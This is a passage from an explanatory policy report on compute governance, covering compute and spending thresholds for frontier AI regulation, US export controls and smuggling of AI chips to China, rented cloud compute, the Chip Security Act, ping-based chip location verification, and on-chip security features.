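Compute is a proxy for capabilities, which regulators could instead test directly. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI to define frontier models by the capabilities that make them risky. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and some duties, such as guarding against theft, need to start during training. Tests are also expensive, and there is little agreement on which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that one purpose of regulation is to find out what the dangerous properties are, so a law can't wait until everyone agrees on them. Heim and Koessler would use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to determine what the developer must do.

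A threshold could also move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in that run. The number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year, but their median forecast for the moving threshold stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

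A disadvantage of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run is that one company's run can change every other company's duties. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵, which covers GPT-5 but not Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding xAI's models, the largest run on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025 was Claude Opus 4's, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that were the record, the threshold would fall to 1.5 × 10²⁵ and cover Llama again. The regulator would also have to know the size of the record run, which companies increasingly keep secret.

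A moving threshold also stops covering capabilities that are still dangerous. If the record, and with it the threshold, grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, a model at today's threshold could be matched in a year with a fifteenth of the compute set by the new one. A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator that mainly wants to learn what new models can do, but is poorly suited to dangers that remain after more advanced models appear, such as help with making a biological weapon.

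Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. The rules could apply to any company whose total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a set level. A regulator then wouldn't need to decide how each model's synthetic data counts toward a compute threshold, and would have few companies to oversee, since they estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The rules could also cover dangers not tied to a single model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or an employee sabotaging a safety system. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change faster than legislators can describe them.

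This approach would work well for a model like o1-mini, because it would cover a company as large as OpenAI whatever the size of its models. But it could miss capable companies that spend little. On Denain and Wu's figures, a threshold of $1 billion a year in R&D compute would miss both Z.ai and MiniMax, even though Z.ai's models have recently trailed the frontier in hacking by only about half a year.

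Counting dollars raises some of the same problems as counting operations. A company might move spending to a partner or label research as something else. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes standards for counting both, designed to prevent such gaming without penalizing developers for spending money to reduce risks.

The American state laws combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. If such a company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Revenue is easy to check, but it measures sales, not research. A startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would avoid the additional duties, though a trigger based on R&D spending would cover it.

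## Controlling who can buy or rent AI chips

Export controls restrict who can buy AI chips, whereas compute thresholds put duties on developers that already have them. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to keep its best AI chips out of China. This is the largest practical test of whether a government can deny others access to compute.

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China must apply for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The government has denied these licenses by default since 2022, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the United States also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American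 technology.

A license binds the seller, but the seller often doesn't know who will end up with the chip. Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each transaction is an opportunity to divert it.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which chips need a license mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

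**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers**

Multiplying by the bit length makes different number formats comparable. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 in either format.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chip area (mm²) | TPP per mm² |
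|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,990 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 |

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 only just met both conditions. Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips and selling the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the originals. Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS stopped the sales, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

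In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about links, so that the rule covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. With that threshold alone, Nvidia could have avoided the rule by cutting the H100 design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, and a buyer could have bought four times as many. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters and doesn't change when a chip is cut into smaller ones. The 2023 rule also covers any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600, so Nvidia would have to cut the H100 design into ten chips to avoid it.

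A milder set of controls applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below both the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds.

TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, which equal only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed.

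### Policy since 2025

The Biden administration's last major chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, extended licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would have faced national caps, initially 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the replacement rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

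Policy on sales to China changed direction more than once. BIS began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

Licenses for the H200 reportedly allow up to 75,000 chips per customer, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. At 40% utilization, that many could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in a little over six months. But China's response to the offer was lukewarm, and Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

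Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. It contains three measures on chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months. Shortly before the text came out, Faisal reported that Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
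- **The MATCH Act** would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which mainly affects ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened it. By Faisal's account, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier version banned such work outright.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to keep track of exported chips.

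Neither chamber had voted on the negotiated text when it came out, though the House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing if they stay in the bill. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the previous year's bill. Beijing had already objected in July, when lawmakers moved to attach the three bills to the defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes the lawmakers' move as a new escalation.

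### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips into China using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and found purchases by universities as well as shipments through Southeast Asia. The total is much harder to estimate because it includes undetected smuggling.

One estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which totaled about 280,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's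 sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court.

Epoch AI then adjusts its estimate down for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and up for undetected cases. Its central guess is that investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based this guess partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

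The other estimate starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters have found between 70 and 100 such sellers. If 75 sellers each sell 1,600 chips a year, figures near the middle of the ranges Epoch AI uses for 2024, the market comes to 120,000 chips. Some buyers also arrange their own imports, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

| Estimate for 2024 and 2025 | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
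|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips, which fits Epoch AI's count. (ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 is in a different unit.) Epoch AI gets more H100-equivalents per chip because it assumes smugglers moved more Blackwells in 2025. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because both build on the same CNAS estimate for 2024.

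Smuggling also changes with the export rules. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during the roughly three months when the United States blocked H20 sales, and that Blackwells were the most popular.

CNAS (2025) concludes that smuggling on this scale significantly undermines the controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. These chips are probably less useful than the total suggests, because many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds at a time and Nvidia won't service a cluster built from them. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are more worrying because they involve enough chips for frontier training if the chips all went to one company.

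### What China has

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need for training and use, was nearly the same.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
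| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

About two-thirds of the total therefore comes from foreign chips, more than three years after the controls began.

Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of the domestic compute, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. On paper, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 H100s, and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to about 2.5, so it takes more than three 910Cs to match one B200. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always deliver their advertised performance. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold between 160,000 and 470,000 chips, most of them much weaker.

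The apparent size of the American lead in AI chips depends on how they are counted. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. This understates the gap because it counts an H20 the same as a more powerful B200. In H100-equivalents, China's 2.8 million are about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide.

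CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough compute in one place for a single company to match the leading American ones. On that measure, China is further behind. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, slightly more than ChinaTalk's figure for all companies in China combined.

### A longer lead or a stronger rival?

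Supporters argue that controls preserve this gap because China cannot yet replace the chips it is denied. According to CNAS, only two of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers are also willing to pay smugglers for restricted chips, which suggests that they lack adequate substitutes. Despite the controls, Chinese models have followed American ones within months. But a company with few chips also struggles to run many experiments or serve many users, and those uses take most of a leading developer's compute.

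Opponents argue that controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise lose to Nvidia. A company that could buy H100s freely would have little reason to use slower Chinese chips with less mature software. When controls force it to, Huawei gets revenue and engineers learn to work with its products. Flynn's 2020 advice to keep selling chips rested partly on this argument.

The American offers of 2025 are the closest thing to a test of this argument. If controls were the main reason for China's drive toward self-sufficiency, relaxing them should have weakened it. Instead, Beijing restricted imports of the H20 and has pressed Chinese companies to use domestic chips. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds that Beijing was considering restrictions on chip imports. Opponents of the controls can reply that those imposed in 2022 had already made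 China seek self-sufficiency, since a government that has been cut off once won't rely on the same supplier again. Either way, the episode suggests that selling chips now would do little to make China dependent on American suppliers.

China also wants to make its own chips, but its output depends on chipmaking machines and on whether foreign factories will take orders from Chinese designers. This is why the MATCH Act could matter more in the long run than a ban on Blackwells. BIS has also told factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip if its designer isn't on an approved list, and its November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, as Morrison Foerster explains. If these controls work, China's push for self-sufficiency will face a shortage of production capacity, but if China gets around them, the controls on chips will have helped create a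 competitor.

Controls can also cause harm outside the chip industry. When the United States extended them in 2025 to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms, China imposed sweeping limits on rare earth exports, partly in response and partly because of American tariffs. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. Both governments backed down in a one-year truce. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes Washington's choice as between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them firmly, but considers something in between more likely than either.

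### Why chip rules miss rented compute

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, no chip enters China. Export rules traditionally apply to the movement of goods and technology, so the rental is legal even if BIS would not let the company buy the same chips.

Tan distinguishes between rentals of chips located abroad and rentals of chips located in the United States. BIS could always have limited rentals abroad by attaching conditions to the licenses for chips sent to foreign data centers, but for years it chose not to. It has much less power over rentals in the United States, because selling chips to a company that uses them there isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

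The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider covered 15,000 B200s, enough to repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in about a month. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data. But Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have mainly used chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Tan's report is technically plausible because training needs little contact with the customer.

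American data centers supply about 13% of China's rented compute, according to a Center for Technology and Statecraft report described in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). The report attributes most of that share to ByteDance and estimates that the company will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the figure could range from 10,000 to 200,000.

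The main argument for restricting rentals is that they should be treated like sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. However, rentals give a government something it can threaten to cut off, though Tan notes that this threat is useful only until someone carries it out. Rentals may also let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, especially in data centers in the United States, which may be why Chinese companies mostly rent elsewhere. Strict rules could also lead data centers in Southeast Asia to buy Chinese chips, once China has enough to export.

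### Asking cloud companies to check their customers

Restricting rentals requires knowing who the customers are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government, much as banks do when they look for money laundering. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who rent a lot of compute, keep records, and report training runs above a threshold. They could also refuse service to customers who break the rules.

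Providers could do much of this with billing data alone. Even at full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic, or 14 million in 8-bit. A provider can therefore rule out such a run by any customer that used fewer than 14 million H100-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code. Above that, the provider would have to ask what the customer was doing, because the chip-hours could have gone to inference.

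Customers could still split their work among providers or rent through shell companies. Someone, probably BIS, would therefore have to combine the reports, and BIS already struggles to enforce the hardware rules. Tan suggests focusing on companies already under restrictions, their affiliates, and renters above a set amount of compute.

The Biden administration proposed mandatory customer checks in January 2024 but never put them into force. The milder Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A company would have nothing to report if it chose not to find out who its customers were.

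### The remote-access rule and the bills in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS began reviewing Chinese rentals in the summer of 2026, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

Under the rule, a company needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to customers headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The test is based on the headquarters of the ultimate parent company, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,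 Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, expects smugglers to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe, according to Rogelberg.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are roughly seven times over it. A customer just below it would need about four years to repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training effort at one site. It applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies might stay below it.

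The November rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would allow, but not require, BIS to regulate remote access to them as an export, with civil and criminal penalties for cloud companies that don't comply. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which needed Senate approval as of May 2026.

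The defense bill may overtake it. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiated text would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, rather than only allowing it to do so.

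## Verifying where chips are

The US government has no reliable way to tell where a chip ends up after it leaves the factory. BIS officials visit some buyers abroad, and prosecutors have uncovered several smuggling rings, but nobody routinely checks that chips stay where their licenses say they should. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he told senators that, regretfully, he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them.

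Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The leading proposal relies on the time a message takes to reach the chip and come back. Brass and Aarne set it out in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

### How a ping limits the distance

The check needs a trusted server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, and a chip with its own cryptographic key. It has four steps:

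1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one. The conversion in the last step is simple:

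**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, this rules out China, because even the island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away. It does not show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia.

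Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Heavy traffic, an indirect cable route, a slow computer or an owner who deliberately holds back the reply will all lengthen the round trip, but nothing can shorten it below the time the signal needs. A chip in Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so over fiber its reply takes at least 45 milliseconds. Its owner can make it 60 but can't make it 10. (Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore read 10 milliseconds as 1,500 km, which still rules out China.)

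A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little, because the chip may be abroad or just have a bad connection. The owner therefore has to prove where the chip is.

*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* points out that the closer a data center is to the nearest restricted border, the faster the reply must be. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds. Real networks are often too slow for that. The same post assumes a delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer, six times the ideal figure for fiber. At that rate, a chip 100 km from the server replies after 6 milliseconds, which shows only that it is within 600 km. A verifier can narrow the range by placing servers closer to the data centers, or by using several servers and finding where the possible areas overlap.

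A more ambitious system would estimate the chip's location using the normal delays on each route. IAPS calls this the general geolocation problem, and it is harder to solve securely. Someone with a private fiber line, free of other traffic, gets faster replies than the system expects, and added delay can also distort the estimate. It is a narrower task to show only that a chip is not in a restricted country, and Brass and Aarne thought a feature for that was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

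### What the method assumes about the key

The timing shows that a device holding the right key is near the server, which locates the chip only if the key exists nowhere else. If someone copied the key, another device in a permitted place could answer for a chip that had been taken abroad. The method also needs a correct record of which key belongs to which chip, and landmark servers that nobody has tampered with.

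Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that smugglers with physical access to a chip may be able to extract a key from it. They propose recognizing each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were small, and a system for export controls would have to distinguish between millions of chips.

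IAPS expects that combining location checks with a central chip registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most adversaries other than states. This exception matters because the controls on China are aimed at a state.

### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, assesses five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. To be effective, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation currently meet all four criteria. None of the other methods is secure enough, and some are also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

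The geolocation category includes two alternatives to pings, both far more precise. The figures are from IAPS.

| Method | How it finds the chip | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Satellite signals | 3–100 m | Equipment to fake the signals costs about $200, and real ones may not reach indoors |
| Network topology | Nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers | 50–500 m | Relies on insecure public infrastructure and usually needs an added antenna |
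| Ping | Round-trip time to known servers | 10–1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs a network of secure servers |

For export controls, a rough location that is hard to fake is more useful than a precise one that is easy to fake.

Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two qualifying methods would cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is plausible because inspectors have to travel to every site, while a server can check another chip for almost nothing. The CSET researchers still want inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious pings. They recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

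The simulation shows which method is cheaper but doesn't estimate how much smuggling either would stop. Feldgoise expects location verification to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says it's impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET says pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. Well-resourced adversaries might also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

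Pings also can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that an American company or an intermediary with ties to China might be using a chip in a Singapore server. This is a serious gap because, on ChinaTalk's central estimates, Chinese companies probably get more than twice as much compute from chips rented abroad as from smuggled ones. Every one of those rented chips could pass a location check. The article also claims that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but that is less of a problem because export enforcement doesn't need it. An occasional ping would show whether a chip was still outside China.

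### Registries and random inspections

A location check is much more useful if the regulator knows where each chip is supposed to be. The chip registry that Sastry and colleagues proposed could provide that information if it recorded where each chip is in use as well as who bought it. Similarly, every mobile phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse service if that number is on a list of stolen phones.

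On its own, a registry contains only what sellers and owners have reported. If a reseller enters a false address, the registry will show the false address until somebody checks. Random inspections can test the records without anyone having to look at every chip. If a share f of a company's chips is missing and an inspector asks to see n of them, chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is:

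**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1% of a company's chips are missing, an inspector needs to check about 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. That number is nearly the same whether the company has 10,000 chips or 100,000. Larger diversions are much easier to catch. About 37% of the chips Megaspeed imported were unaccounted for. An inspector with a list of those imports who asked to see seven chips at random would have had about a 96% chance of picking at least one that was not there. A missing chip doesn't prove smuggling, but it does justify further questions.

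The inspector needs the registry for this, because a company that picks which chips to show will pick ones it still has. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company with advance notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some of their visits unannounced for the same reason.

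Regulators can use pings to check on chips between inspections. If a chip's usual round-trip time suddenly changes, or the chip stops answering, somebody may have moved it. The network may also have changed, or the owner may have switched the chip off, so the regulator would need a way to identify false alarms. Inspections are the practical choice for secure data centers that have no internet connection.

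### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would make measures like these a legal requirement. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported chip in the two export-control categories for advanced AI hardware.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version, which Rehman quotes at length. It defines the mechanism broadly to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, such as pings and periodic on-site audits or inventories. The Commerce Department decides which to require. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

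Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. An owner therefore couldn't satisfy the rule just by keeping a chip from responding to pings. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering.

The committee's version gives the government much longer than the original did:

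| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | Final rule within 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

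On the March timetable, if the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones by about December 2030, though the department could act sooner. One year is not unreasonable for the first step. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, an IAPS report co-authored by Avellar, lists methods that IAPS thinks are practical within about a year.

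The March version also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore generally not cover chips already abroad until they changed hands or crossed another border.

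On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package of chip measures, including the Act, for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the negotiated defense bill, which includes the Act, was due to go to the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then to final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

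### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him something different in private. When he raised the technical requirements, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster gave this account to MIT Technology Review, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the claim depends on Foster's memory.

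Nvidia's product is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed at the time that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays, a method also used in the 2024 proposal.

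Location checks seem feasible, since customers of the largest chip designer already use them. But there is little evidence of how well they would hold up against people trying to defeat them, because the designer's system, Fleet Intelligence, has so far run on the chips of customers who agreed to install it.

Another objection was timing, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. That delay matters only if the checks need new hardware. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reads Nvidia's documentation as showing that the processors already contain the necessary key. If so, a software update might be enough, and one IAPS estimate is that this could take as little as six months. Transformer also mentions a demonstration on H100s, which went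 on sale in 2022.

Verifying chip locations would probably be affordable, though estimates of the cost vary. Brass and Aarne thought a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each. Even the top of that range is about half a percent of the $2.5 billion in servers that prosecutors say Supermicro employees diverted.

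Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips, around 1% of the roughly 10 million that Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News also reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement and has not said what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement relies on signed reports, which reportedly work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so it leaves out the H100 and H200. It also doesn't cover servers that a reseller diverts before any cloud company installs them. The Chip Security Act could cover that case, because its duty begins when the chip is exported.

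## Chips that enforce limits on their own use

A location check can show that someone has taken a chip to a forbidden country, but it doesn't stop the chip from working there. Several proposals would build limits into the hardware, so that a chip slows down or stops if its owner breaks a rule or lacks a license. Most rely on security functions that chipmakers developed for other purposes, such as protecting cloud customers' data.

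### Security functions in current chips

These limits build on the secret (private) key in each chip, which location checks also rely on. The chip signs messages with this key, and no other device can forge its signature.

Secure boot also uses signatures. Whenever the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls its basic functions. If an owner has altered the firmware to remove a limit, the chip won't start. The owner might instead reinstall an older version that the manufacturer signed before the limit existed. Rollback protection stops this with a counter that records the oldest permitted version and can only go up.

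In attestation, the chip uses its private key to sign a report about its software, such as its firmware version. Isolated execution runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's owner can't read or change it. Together, these functions let an outsider confirm which program processed some data without seeing the data.

Nvidia's H100 has most of these functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) cites Nvidia's documentation of secure boot and rollback protection, and Ansari describes the key, attestation reports and isolated execution. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) found that Nvidia's isolated execution did not yet work across the multiple servers that frontier training requires.

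| Function | What it prevents | On the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Another device posing as the chip | Yes |
| Secure boot and signed firmware | Use of altered firmware | Yes |
| Rollback protection | A return to older firmware | Yes |
| Attestation | False claims about the chip's software | Yes |
| Isolated execution | Spying on or changing a running program | Within one server, as of April 2025 |
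| Tamper resistance | Physical attacks on the chip | Little |

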